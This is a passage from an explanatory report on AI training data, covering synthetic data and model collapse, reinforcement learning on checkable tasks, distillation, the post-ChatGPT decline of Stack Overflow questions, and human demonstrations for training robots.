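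*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic, proving for a simplified type of model that mixing in human data doesn't solve the problem unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. According to *Context Collapse*, even one synthetic example in a thousand can stop further improvement. The two results are less contradictory than they sound, because one concerns whether the error grows without limit and the other whether more data keeps reducing it. *Position* (2025) adds that, in one earlier analysis, a fixed share of human data is sufficient but not necessary to prevent collapse. When synthetic data accumulates alongside human data, the error stays bounded even though the human share falls towards zero.

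Tests on real mixtures are mostly encouraging. Niklaus and colleagues varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90% and beat the web baseline at every share tested, with the best results between 60% and 80%. Kang and colleagues found no deterioration from rephrased text, but mixtures with generated textbooks showed patterns that the theory of collapse predicts. Both teams tested only one round of generation, so their results don't show what would happen over many rounds.

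The theory also assumes that nobody checks the output. A developer who throws away wrong answers adds information the model didn't have, and reinforcement learning depends on this.

### Answers that a program can check

DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason at length without human demonstrations. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company took the base version of DeepSeek-V3 and trained it only by reinforcement learning. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and a program rewarded correct final answers in the required format. It made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives.

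The machine generated all of the attempts and identified which kinds of reasoning succeeded, but most of the rest came from people. The base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. The data included a great deal of mathematics and code, and therefore many worked solutions. DeepSeek says that it did not deliberately add synthetic data, but that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Some of the base model's knowledge may therefore have come from human data that OpenAI had collected.

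The tasks also came largely from people. DeepSeek lists 26,000 mathematics questions, including exam and competition problems, along with 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, some of them machine-made. It also took 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from GitHub. The mathematics grader compared each answer with a reference answer, and DeepSeek left out proofs because it could not check them reliably.

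Even tests written by a model can contain human judgment. For thousands of contest problems whose tests weren't public, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generated candidate tests. DeepSeek then used human contestants' submissions to decide which tests to keep. It discarded tests that correct submissions failed, and chose from the remainder those that exposed errors in incorrect submissions.

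R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For the finished R1, annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, a model imitated their edits, and people checked the results. DeepSeek also added general examples and preference-based training. The AIME score rose only from 77.9% to 79.8%, but the score on ArenaHard, which measures how much a judge likes the answers, rose from 53.6 to 92.3. The additional data mostly made the model more pleasant and useful to work with.

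Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, also removed the human problems. Their model invents its own coding tasks, each with a program, an input and an output. It then works out one of the three from the other two, and Python runs the code to check the result. For setting a task, the model gets a reward of 1 minus its own success rate, or zero if it always succeeds or always fails. This favors tasks that are hard but possible, so a task it solves a quarter of the time gets 0.75. The only example at the start was a program that returns its input.

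A 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model trained this way improved its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-curated problems scored 48.6. But "zero data" describes only this last stage of training. The base model had been through ordinary pretraining, and people had designed the three types of task, the instructions and the checks for valid programs.

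The choice of base model made a large difference. With Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the same method raised the average by only 3.2 points, from 16.0 to 19.2, while training on human-set mathematics problems raised it by 4.5 points. Among the Qwen coding models, larger ones gained more. This comparison shows that training on self-made tasks depends heavily on what the model already knows, but it can't measure pretraining's contribution, because Qwen and Llama differ in much besides their human text.

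AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, started with the rules, random parameters and no human games (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). It played against itself and learned from wins, draws and losses. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a leading program built with a lot of human chess knowledge, after four hours, and later lost none of 100 games against it. During training, it also rediscovered the 12 openings that people play most often.

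Chess allows this for two reasons. Its rules fully define success, and every game produces a result, so a program can learn even from random moves. A language model, by contrast, needs pretraining on human text before any of its attempts succeed. Running the code it writes can then show whether that code returns a given output, but not whether it is worth writing, and no set of rules defines a good contract or a good diagnosis. Formal mathematics, where AI has now settled problems that people could not, is closer to chess because a program can check every step of a proof.

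### What distillation leaves out of the accounts

Distillation can make a model look as if it required far less compute than it did. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT that kept 97% of BERT's performance and took 3% of its training compute. In a table of models, that looks like a compute-efficiency gain of more than 30-fold. But DistilBERT couldn't have existed without BERT, and training the two together took 103% of the compute used for BERT alone.

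Neither figure is simply wrong, because a fair account of a copy's compute depends on how many copies share the teacher, which outsiders rarely know. If developers make 100 such copies from one teacher, each copy's share of the teacher's compute is 1%, which brings its total to 4%. The saving is then real, although someone still has to train the teacher.

Distillation hides some of the human data a model depends on. The Olmo team's reasoning examples came mostly from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, so whatever people had written for those two models also helped Olmo, but no count of Olmo's training tokens includes it. Someone who compares only the datasets of distilled models could conclude that AI now needs much less human data, when these models are using the same human data indirectly.

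Distillation affects historical estimates of software progress because a distilled model appears to do more with less compute, and fitted trends include that gain in software progress. Distillation is unlikely to explain the whole trend, because some studies that Epoch AI reviewed tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very rapid progress.

If people stopped supplying new data, developers behind the frontier could keep improving for a while by copying the leaders' models. The leaders have no stronger model to copy, as Zhao and colleagues point out, so they would have to rely on methods such as reinforcement learning that produce something their existing models don't already have.

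### Whether fast catch-up shows that data drives progress

Patel uses distillation to argue that data is the main driver of AI progress. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he cites an estimate from Epoch AI that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. A rival can collect a model's answers through its public interface, but can't see its training settings, design tweaks or other tricks. Patel reasons that if these hidden methods accounted for most of the progress, catching up would take longer.

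The argument assumes that methods are hard to copy, but often they aren't, because researchers publish papers and change jobs. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the reinforcement-learning algorithm, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem, much of what a competitor would need to try the same thing. Epoch AI notes that easily copied algorithms would also let one laboratory catch up soon after another's breakthrough. A short delay would therefore be expected under either explanation.

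Even if rivals do catch up mainly by distillation, the answers they train on contain the benefits of the original model's methods as well as its data. DeepSeek used R1's reasoning to train several smaller models, which then reasoned better than their ordinary versions. The reasoning they copied came largely from trial and error on DeepSeek's chips. Patel would count this reasoning as data, since he describes reinforcement learning as a way of using compute to find good training examples. His claim is more plausible under that definition, but it is no longer a claim about human-supplied data.

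It is also unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up with American ones. The Next Web reported that in September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

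Both sides have an interest in their answer, and neither has published an experiment that would settle the question. A developer could train the same base model with and without a rival's outputs, using the same methods and compute, to measure what distillation adds to the follower's model. Finding out how much of that gain originally came from people would also require knowing what human data the teacher used, and usually only the teacher's developer knows that.

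## The decline of public questions, answers and code

Distillation and rephrasing reuse the stock of text that people have already written. The rate at which people write new text can fall without shrinking that stock.

Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers ask and answer questions, holds roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, according to PPC Land. If the average post has 250 tokens, that comes to about 15 billion tokens, or 0.1% of Llama 3's training text. New posts therefore add little to the total, but they matter because they cover new things. A model can learn how Python loops work from fifteen-year-old answers, but only recent text can describe a fault in a library that came out last month or an update that breaks older code. The same goes for new programming languages and events in the news.

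### Questions on Stack Overflow

KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these counts from the site's public query tool:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| August 2026 | 1,019 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

October's count stood at 808 on the 24th. At September's rate, a whole year of questions would add about 0.05% to the archive.

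The tool omits deleted questions. Older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the true decline is probably a little steeper. Counts also change with the date of the query. PPC Land reported 1,442 questions for July 2026, and a later query found 1,175. These differences are very small compared with the 99% fall since ChatGPT's release.

### How much of the fall ChatGPT caused

The most careful causal estimate covers only the first six months. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four forums whose users had less reason or less opportunity to switch to ChatGPT. Two were for university and research mathematics, at which the early free version of ChatGPT was poor. The others were the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming forum, because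 OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in either country. The comparison ran from January 2022 to May 2023 and used this formula:

ln(weekly posts) = forum effect + week effect + β × (1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release, otherwise 0)

The forum effect accounts for differences in size, and the week effect for anything that affected all five forums at once, such as holidays. β is the remaining change, specific to Stack Overflow. It was estimated at −0.163, or 15% fewer posts (1 − e^−0.163) on average over the six months. The gap widened as more people took up ChatGPT, and levelled off at about 25% by the end of April 2023.

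These figures combine questions and answers. Questions alone fell by an average of 10%, though the evidence for this was weaker. Experienced users in particular cut back on answering, possibly because they had fewer readers.

The result held when Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues started the comparison in 2019, allowed each forum its own trend, or left out the Russian and Chinese forums. Some people in Russia and China reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which would make the estimate too low. The researchers didn't extend the method past mid-2023 because models then got better at mathematics and became available in both countries, so the comparison forums were no longer a fair baseline.

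The rest of the decline has no equally good estimate, but the earlier trend allows a rough one. Questions fell by about 7% a year between the 2014 peak and ChatGPT's release. At that pace, the site would have received about 82,000 questions in September 2026, but it received 969.

In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) compared the winter of ChatGPT's release with the previous winter. They found that questions fell across Stack Overflow's 50 most popular topics, while posting in Reddit communities about the same subjects showed no decline. They attribute the difference to stronger social ties on Reddit, where people come partly for company.

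*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) supports the finding about Reddit but raises doubts about some of the methods used in earlier papers. It compares 26 communities that exchange information with 90 hobby communities, and rules out a fall of more than 3.4%. Repeating the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed showed that the two kinds of community were already drifting apart, at rates similar to the effects that earlier papers had attributed to ChatGPT. This drift is a problem for comparisons with the previous year, like the one by Burtch and colleagues, but less so for a design that compares forums over the same weeks and checks their earlier trends. Ordinary drift also would not explain a site's fall from 109,000 questions a month to under 1,000.

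### Other explanations

Activity on Stack Overflow was declining long before ChatGPT. Many programmers blame its moderators, who closed questions quickly and could be harsh with beginners. Some users had left for video tutorials and, from about 2020, for chat groups on Discord and Telegram, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* describes. The archive had also grown so large that people could often find an existing answer instead of asking.

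These explanations fit a slow decline better than a sudden one. Duplicates make up only about 3% of posts, so a drop in repeated questions couldn't account for the 25% fall. Moderators began a strike in June 2023, after the period that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues studied.

The site's ban on AI-written answers is harder to rule out as a cause, since it came five days after ChatGPT's release. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), a study of Reddit moderators, cites work that found the ban reduced the number and quality of posts. The ban may therefore have caused some of the early fall. The later collapse was probably also self-reinforcing, because people stop asking questions on a site where few others answer.

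### Which questions disappeared

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that as posting declined, the proportion of posts with negative scores stayed flat for both questions and answers. Votes therefore give no evidence that the decline was limited to repetitive or careless questions, whose loss would have mattered little to model developers.

The questions did become harder. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI model to grade the difficulty of a sample of 54,600 questions about Python. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The decline in easy questions was almost entirely in subjects that already had many posts. A model can learn from those posts, so one more question adds little.

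Han and colleagues' conclusion that complex and less common knowledge "persists" applies only to its share, not to the number of questions. If the whole site followed the Python pattern, advanced questions fell from about 16,400 in November 2022 to 2,200 in December 2025, a drop of 86%. Similarly, the tag for OpenAI's programming interface, a new tool, grew from 0.008% to 0.15% of the total, but 0.15% of September's questions would be one or two.

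Studies differ on who is leaving. Burtch and colleagues found that the accounts still posting were increasingly old ones, whereas del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found the smallest fall, 8%, among first-time posters. A University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors found that highly rated users were withdrawing faster, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) reports that on seven other sites in the same network, Stack Exchange, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half where AI answers best, while committed regulars barely changed. These studies measure different things (posts, account age, length of stay), so they can't show whether the sites are losing mainly current experts or newcomers who might have become experts.

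Language models may also have written some of what is still posted. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, counted how often 56 words that language models overuse appeared in 3.8 million answers on 170 sites, excluding Stack Overflow. From spring 2023, these words were about 14% more common than expected from their earlier trend. The rise was about 29% on the sites where people had edited answers least, and zero on the sites where they had edited them most. The count can't show how many answers a model wrote, but it suggests that the amount of human writing on some sites has fallen by more than the number of posts.

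### Wikipedia

The evidence of a decline is much weaker for Wikipedia. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 write versions of 2,206 popular, fairly new articles, and sorted the articles by how closely its version matched the original. Among articles up to six months old, those GPT-3.5 could imitate well lost about 29,000 views and seven edits a month relative to the others after ChatGPT's release, though the difference in edits could be due to chance. In the underlying figures, activity on the well-imitated articles hardly changed, and the gap opened mainly because activity on the others rose. An earlier study of Wikipedia as a whole found no significant drop.

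Editors can also use AI. On Korean Wikipedia, a tool based on a language model produced much longer articles, and much of the added text remained weeks later, according to *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026). An encyclopedia can therefore keep growing without a matching increase in human writing.

### Code and the people who write it

The same is true of public code. Suppose a project goes from 100 changes a month to 200, and AI agents write 60% of the new total. The project has doubled its output, but people now write 80 changes a month, down from 100.

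Many projects on GitHub, the largest host of public code, now use coding agents. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15 to 19% of projects showed traces of them by October 2025. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of unfinished agent work, cites an estimate of 22 to 29% for February 2026. Agents' share of the work is smaller. In the projects that *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) followed, commits (saved changes) with an AI label rose from 1.6% of the total in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026, leaving out routine bots. All these figures are probably too low, because a programmer can paste in a model's code without leaving a trace.

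When an agent writes the code, someone usually still decides what to build and whether to accept it, but less of that judgment may reach the public record. In *Coding Alone?*, Jiang (2026) followed about 38,000 freelance developers on GitHub from 2019 to 2025. Before AI tools spread, developers commented on and reviewed other people's work more in the quarters when they produced more code. After mid-2022 this link weakened by about 44%, most for requests for information and help with faults. Among 237 surveyed developers, the change followed the date each said they had adopted AI. A weaker link doesn't prove that total discussion fell, and developers who adopt AI early may differ in other ways.

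AI directly disrupted the work of volunteers who decompile old video games, which means rebuilding readable source code from the finished program. The site decomp.dev opened in 2024 and displayed each project's progress to motivate contributors (Rétrologie, *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*). In October 2026 its operator, Luke Street, announced that the public index would close. He blamed low-effort AI contributions and people who used AI to build on the volunteers' projects without working with them, according to *KI-Müll zwingt decomp.dev zum Herunterfahren* (Adam, 2026). The site is keeping its records of existing projects, and volunteers can continue their work elsewhere.

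The decompilation community may not be representative of others, because a program can check rebuilt code against the original game. This lets AI produce large amounts of correct code with little human help, so the supply of code may well grow as the community shrinks.

### Limits on collecting public text

Site owners can also restrict access to the text that people still publish. They can block crawlers, charge for access, or list unwelcome crawlers in a file called robots.txt, though a crawler can ignore that file. Reddit now charges for large-scale use of its data interface, and in 2024 OpenAI made agreements with Reddit and Stack Overflow.

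Such limits restrict access to new pages more than older ones, since copies of the older ones already circulate. They also favour developers who can afford a licence. But even licensed developers can't get posts that nobody writes, and Burtch and colleagues warn that falling activity may undermine licensing agreements.

### Private logs as a replacement

The best reason to think AI developers have lost little is that programmers still ask questions. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers in its surveys who use AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. They now ask chatbots and coding agents, whose makers can receive far more questions than any public site did.

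An agent's logs can also hold more detail than a public thread. A thread usually has a question, a few finished answers and some votes. A log can include the project's files, each attempted fix, the error messages, the test results and the user's corrections. If the agent tries three fixes for a fault in a new library and the third passes the tests, the log contains a worked solution that may never have appeared online. The log could also become a task for reinforcement learning.

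But the person in a chat usually doesn't know the answer. On Stack Overflow, a stranger who had met the same fault or written the library could supply it, but no such person takes part in a chat. If the model fails and the user gives up, the log shows only that a problem exists, and if the user stops replying, it may not show even that. Logs are therefore a good substitute when running the code reveals the answer, but a poorer one when the answer depends on someone else's experience.

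Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues write that data from these conversations belongs to the companies that own the models, but those companies can't always train on it. Business contracts commonly forbid the provider to train on a customer's data, and many consumer services let users opt out. The company that stores the logs may therefore not be allowed to train on some of the most useful ones, which come from professionals working on large private projects.

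The shift favours companies that already have many users, because smaller developers and academic researchers could download every Stack Overflow thread but can't see a rival's logs. Programmers also lose a public record. Someone with a bug could once find a thread about it from two years earlier, along with a comment that the fix no longer worked in version 3. Stack Overflow is now testing a public site where AI agents share and check solutions, according to a company statement in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). That might restore some of the supply of public answers, though machines would write many of them.

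None of these studies measured whether the decline has made any model worse. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues argue that it will limit future models, but their data covers only posts. One could test this directly by training the same model with and without the posts made since 2022, then asking both versions about software released after that date. Models have become far better at programming while people almost stopped posting questions, so other inputs have more than made up for any general loss. Models may still be worse at helping with new or obscure tools than they would have been without the decline, but common coding benchmarks rarely test this.

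## Human demonstrations in robot learning

Language models had already learned from years of answers to programmers' questions online before programmers stopped posting them. Robot developers never had a similar archive, and Potter (2026) notes in *How to Train Your Robot* that no public stock of robot data compares with web text. Many people have filmed themselves cooking or folding laundry, but the videos don't contain the commands that would make a robot do the same. Developers have had to create most of their robot data on purpose, so robotics shows the effect of additional human data more directly than language does.

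### Driving a robot

The traditional way to collect this data is teleoperation. A person moves controls linked to a robot and makes it pour water, say, while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. In training, the model receives the images and joint positions from one moment and predicts the operator's next movement. A common measure of its error is

error = ‖a* − â‖²

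where a* is the movement the operator actually made and â is the model's prediction, both written as lists of numbers such as joint angles. Learning by copying demonstrations is called imitation learning. It resembles next-token prediction, with movements in place of words.

Potter explains that teleoperated data suits the robot well because it comes from that robot, but it is expensive and only part of it is useful. Operators often can't feel what the robot touches, which makes delicate work clumsy. Teleoperation is also monotonous. One operator interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) can spend eight hours a day pouring coffee over and over.

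The time needed to build a dataset follows from

usable hours per year = robots × operator hours per robot × usable share

Suppose a company has 100 robots, each with one operator who works 2,000 hours a year, and 60% of that time yields usable recordings. The company would collect 120,000 usable hours a year. At that rate, collecting half a million hours would take just over four years, and ten million would take 83 years. With 1,000 robots, ten million hours would take about eight years.

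These assumptions are close to the plans of one real site. The Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics has more than 150 robots at its training base, according to *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (Zhang, 2026). *具身智能训练场 机器人“上课”忙* (贾, 2026) gives the base's capacity as 180,000 hours a year, which is at most 1,200 per robot. The base has so far delivered nearly 30,000 hours of high-quality data to outside customers. China had more than 70 such sites by June 2026, with over 40 more planned or under construction.

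### The 100,000-year gap

The best-known figure for the shortage comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of the warehouse-robot company Ambi Robotics. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model, using a conversion from Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Reading Llama 3's training text alone, 15 trillion tokens or about 11 trillion words, would take a person about 89,000 years at 240 words a minute without sleep.

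The largest teleoperated dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, and its owners had collected it in under a year. At that rate, collecting as much data for a robot as ChatGPT was trained on would take 100,000 years.

Collection is already much faster than that. In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist was adding over 10,000 hours of recordings a week, according to its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. That is about 59 years of recordings every year. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 1,700 years, but if the rate doubled every year, it would take about 11.

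More fundamentally, reading time doesn't measure how much a robot needs to learn. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a robot may learn little from an hour of video, but that hour also records habits and timing that no text describes. Many robot models also start from networks that have already learned from images and text. 贾 reports an estimate that robots need on the order of ten million hours of real data for their "ChatGPT moment". Goldberg's 100,000 years come to 876 million hours, nearly 90 times as many. A disagreement that large suggests that nobody knows how much data robots need.

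### More recordings of people than of robots

Datasets have grown mainly because developers learned to collect demonstrations without a robot. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the figure for Open X-Embodiment, an early pooled collection. Later figures come from Goldberg, Generalist, *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) and, for a collection by the company Build AI, Labellerr's *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026* (2026). The figures for GR00T 2, Nvidia's newest robot model, come from *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026).

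| Collection | Date | Size | Who or what made the movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | 2023 | over 1 million recordings | 22 types of robot |
| Largest set known to Goldberg | August 2025 | about 8,800 hours | Teleoperated robots |
| GEN-0 | November 2025 | 270,000 hours | People with recording devices |
| *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* | January 2026 | 20,000 hours | Robots |
| GEN-1 | April 2026 | over 500,000 hours | People with recording devices |
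| Egocentric-1M | April 2026 | about 1 million hours | People with cameras |
| GR00T 2, robot part | November 2026 | 23,500 hours | Teleoperated robots |
| GR00T 2, human part | November 2026 | 413,000 hours | People with cameras or hand-held grippers |

The robot recordings in the table grew less than threefold between August 2025 and November 2026, while the largest collection of human recordings grew almost fourfold in five months. Only about 5% of the hours used for GR00T 2 came from robots. Companies may hold larger teleoperated datasets they haven't disclosed.

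Making such recordings takes many people. *Egocentric-100K*, an earlier Build AI collection, contains 100,405 hours of factory video, with about seven hours per worker, which implies some 14,000 workers. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes Memories.ai, a start-up that pays gig workers to film physical tasks and whose customers include three frontier AI laboratories.

### Variety and repetition

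Lin and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on which demonstrations help. They used a hand-held gripper to record people pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad. They varied the number of settings, objects and repetitions, then tested a robot with unfamiliar objects in eight places it had never seen. Performance followed a power law:

1 − score = β × X^(−α)

A score of 1 means perfect performance, X is the number of different settings, each with its own object, and β and α are fitted constants. For the mouse task, the team predicted that a score of 0.99 would need 1,191 settings. With 32 settings the score was about 0.93, so α is roughly 0.5, and halving the gap to a perfect score takes almost four times as many settings.

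When demonstrations were repeated in the same settings, performance levelled off at about 50 per setting, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 settings. Using this approach, four people collected enough data for two new tasks in one afternoon. In new places, the robot succeeded in 87.5% of attempts at folding towels and 90% of attempts at unplugging a charger.

The robot relied on much more data than the team collected that afternoon, because its vision network had already learned from a large collection of images. When the team trained the same network from scratch, the score on pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03. Each model also learned only one task, so the result doesn't show how many demonstrations a robot would need to handle household jobs in general.

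Operators of large collections have reached similar conclusions about variety. Generalist found that the quality and diversity of its data mattered more than its volume. A manager at the Beijing base told 贾 that 10,000 good hours may be worth more than a million repetitive ones. A hundred robots in one building can therefore produce many hours of data with little new information. A Chinese government-affiliated institute has criticised the country's training sites for duplicating one another's scenes.

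Newer studies measure the effect of total hours of training data across many tasks, and most still find gains at the largest sizes tested. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, success on 25 tasks, tested on three types of robot, kept rising as robot data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. For human video, *EgoScale* (2026) finds that each doubling of hours between 1,000 and 20,000 reduces prediction error by nearly the same amount. NVIDIA says this twentyfold increase more than doubled average task completion.

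Even steady gains can require very large amounts of human data. In *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), the success rate on a simulated test under familiar conditions was 69.5% without human video, 71.2% with 100 hours and 80.0% with 10,000. Going from 100 to 10,000 hours added about 4.4 points per tenfold increase. If that trend continued, reaching 90% would require nearly two million hours. But a version with a different attention design and a different way of representing movement reached 87.9% without human video. On this test, changing the method raised the success rate more than adding 10,000 hours of human video did, though the video still helped both versions cope with unfamiliar conditions.

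### Learning from people at work

O’Shei (2026) explains in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that video of people shows what to do with an object but lacks the joint forces, touch signals and motor limits of a particular robot. To get around this, developers can track the hands and convert their path into robot movements. They can also train a model to compress whatever changes between two frames into a short code, and treat that code as the action. Another option is to predict future images as well as movements, as GR00T 2 does, which lets the model learn from video without recorded commands.

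The benefit of human video depends heavily on how researchers process it. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) held the robot data fixed and added up to 5,000 hours of human video. With its compressed codes, average success on three real tasks rose from 55% to 85%. With labels based on hand tracking, it rose to 75% at 3,000 hours but fell back to 55% at 5,000. *UniWAM* (2026) finds that human video begins to help only once the training data reaches about 1,000 hours.

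More human video raised GR00T 2's average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%. Human demonstrations taught a robot to line a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet it, with 65% success and no teleoperation of that task, but the robot still needed general movement data from its own body. *EgoScale* similarly required robot data; its training included matched demonstrations by people and robots (EconoTimes, *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits*, 2026).

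An industry expert cited in the same article estimates that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training. At those prices, 100,000 hours would cost 60 to 80 million yuan (about $9 million to $12 million), mostly for preparation.

Hand-held grippers and wearable devices record movements more precisely than a camera alone, without requiring a robot at each site. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), which used more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings, argues that such devices also widen the range of places and tasks recorded. Gripper demonstrations alone can be enough to teach a new task. GR00T 2 learned to assemble a toy truck this way, with a 60% success rate.

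Generalist's *GEN-1* (2026) gives the highest success rates. Its starting model learned from half a million hours of human recordings and no robot data, and each new task then took about one hour of robot data. Generalist compared three tasks:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

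Generalist trained the same model design on the same task data with and without pretraining on human recordings, and the pretraining raised the average success rate from 19% to 64%. The further rise to 99% reflects more recordings, but also more compute, better methods and practice by trial and error. Generalist says that some other tasks it tried fall short of 99%, and that some would need even higher success rates or speeds to be useful.

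Generalist's GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with roughly 34 for GEN-0 and for Physical Intelligence's π0. Generalist credits this partly to recordings from wearable devices, which capture people moving faster than they can when teleoperating a robot. But GEN-0 also learned from such recordings, so they can't fully explain the difference.

Pretraining greatly reduces the number of demonstrations needed for each new task. GR00T 2 succeeded in 40% of attempts at 50 new tasks with no demonstrations. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five. Five demonstrations amount to less than three minutes of data, according to 易. Google DeepMind says that a version of its Gemini Robotics model adapts to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples, according to gmagazine. Generalist's newer GEN-1.5 can attempt a task after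 a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without further training. *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (华尔街见闻) describes the demonstration as a reminder of something the model can almost do already. People now contribute mainly through the hundreds of thousands of hours of data used in pretraining.

### Simulation and practice

Training in simulation needs the fewest demonstrations and works best for walking. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained one controller on about 1,000 simulated robot designs, and it then worked on real robots without further training. Goldberg argues that handling objects is much harder to simulate, because friction and tiny deformations matter. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass.

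Docca describes robots that practise aligning gears and connecting cables in simulation. One company starts with the GR00T 2 model and uses reinforcement learning in simulation to teach an arm to swap Ethernet cables. The robot practises without an operator, but it builds on what GR00T 2 learned from people.

General-purpose AI models may be another way to avoid demonstrations. 易 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a benchmark of two-armed tasks and that GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on a different one. But GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds per decision, while the fast version of GR00T 2 predicts a movement in about 0.12 seconds. The scores don't show how much robot data went into either general-purpose model.

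Robots can also collect data while they work. Over four years, Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data. That is over 500 an hour per machine, and Goldberg says they drop a few an hour, so they succeed about 99% of the time. People help when a machine fails. Ambi used the data to improve sorting and to teach its machines to stack packages. The approach suits tasks that robots can already do well enough to earn money, and Ambi reached that point by combining machine learning with conventional engineering.

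### Other limits on progress

For simple tasks, an hour or less of demonstrations made on a robot can now be enough, so these demonstrations are no longer the main limit. For a robot that can do most physical jobs, the supply of varied human recordings probably still matters most, but other shortages would limit progress even with unlimited recordings.

Testing robots can take many trials. Lin and colleagues ran more than 15,000 on real robots to study 40,000 demonstrations. High success rates take even longer to verify. GEN-1 folded 200 boxes in a row, but a robot that failed 1.5% of the time would still do that about one time in twenty. To distinguish a 99% success rate from 98% by the usual statistical standards, a developer needs about 2,300 attempts with each model, which takes 39 hours per model at a minute per attempt.

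Tests that take less work may help. *EgoScale* and *UniWAM* found that prediction error on stored recordings tracked real performance, but Lin and colleagues found that it often didn't. *ScaleEvals* (2026) proposes tests in which robots play on their own, so that nobody has to reset the scene.

China shipped over 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, so the number of robots is not the obstacle, at least there. The robots' reliability is harder to judge, because developers publish much less about breakdowns than about successful trials. More demonstrations can teach a robot to recover after dropping a part, but they can't prevent its motors from wearing out or its gripper from breaking.

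Touch is the clearest case where a new kind of human data could help more than adding more of the existing kind. A robot that learns from video alone can see a person tighten a screw but can't tell how hard the person turned it. *EgoExplorer* (Zhang, 2026) presents recordings that combine video, whole-body motion and touch, but they total only 100 hours, one ten-thousandth of the largest video collection.

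## How much data a learner needs

The robot model GR00T 2 learned new tasks from five demonstrations each, but only after training on more than 400,000 hours of recordings. Whether it needs a little data or a lot depends on where one starts counting. Sample efficiency describes how little data a learner needs to reach a given skill, and people use the term for three different situations:

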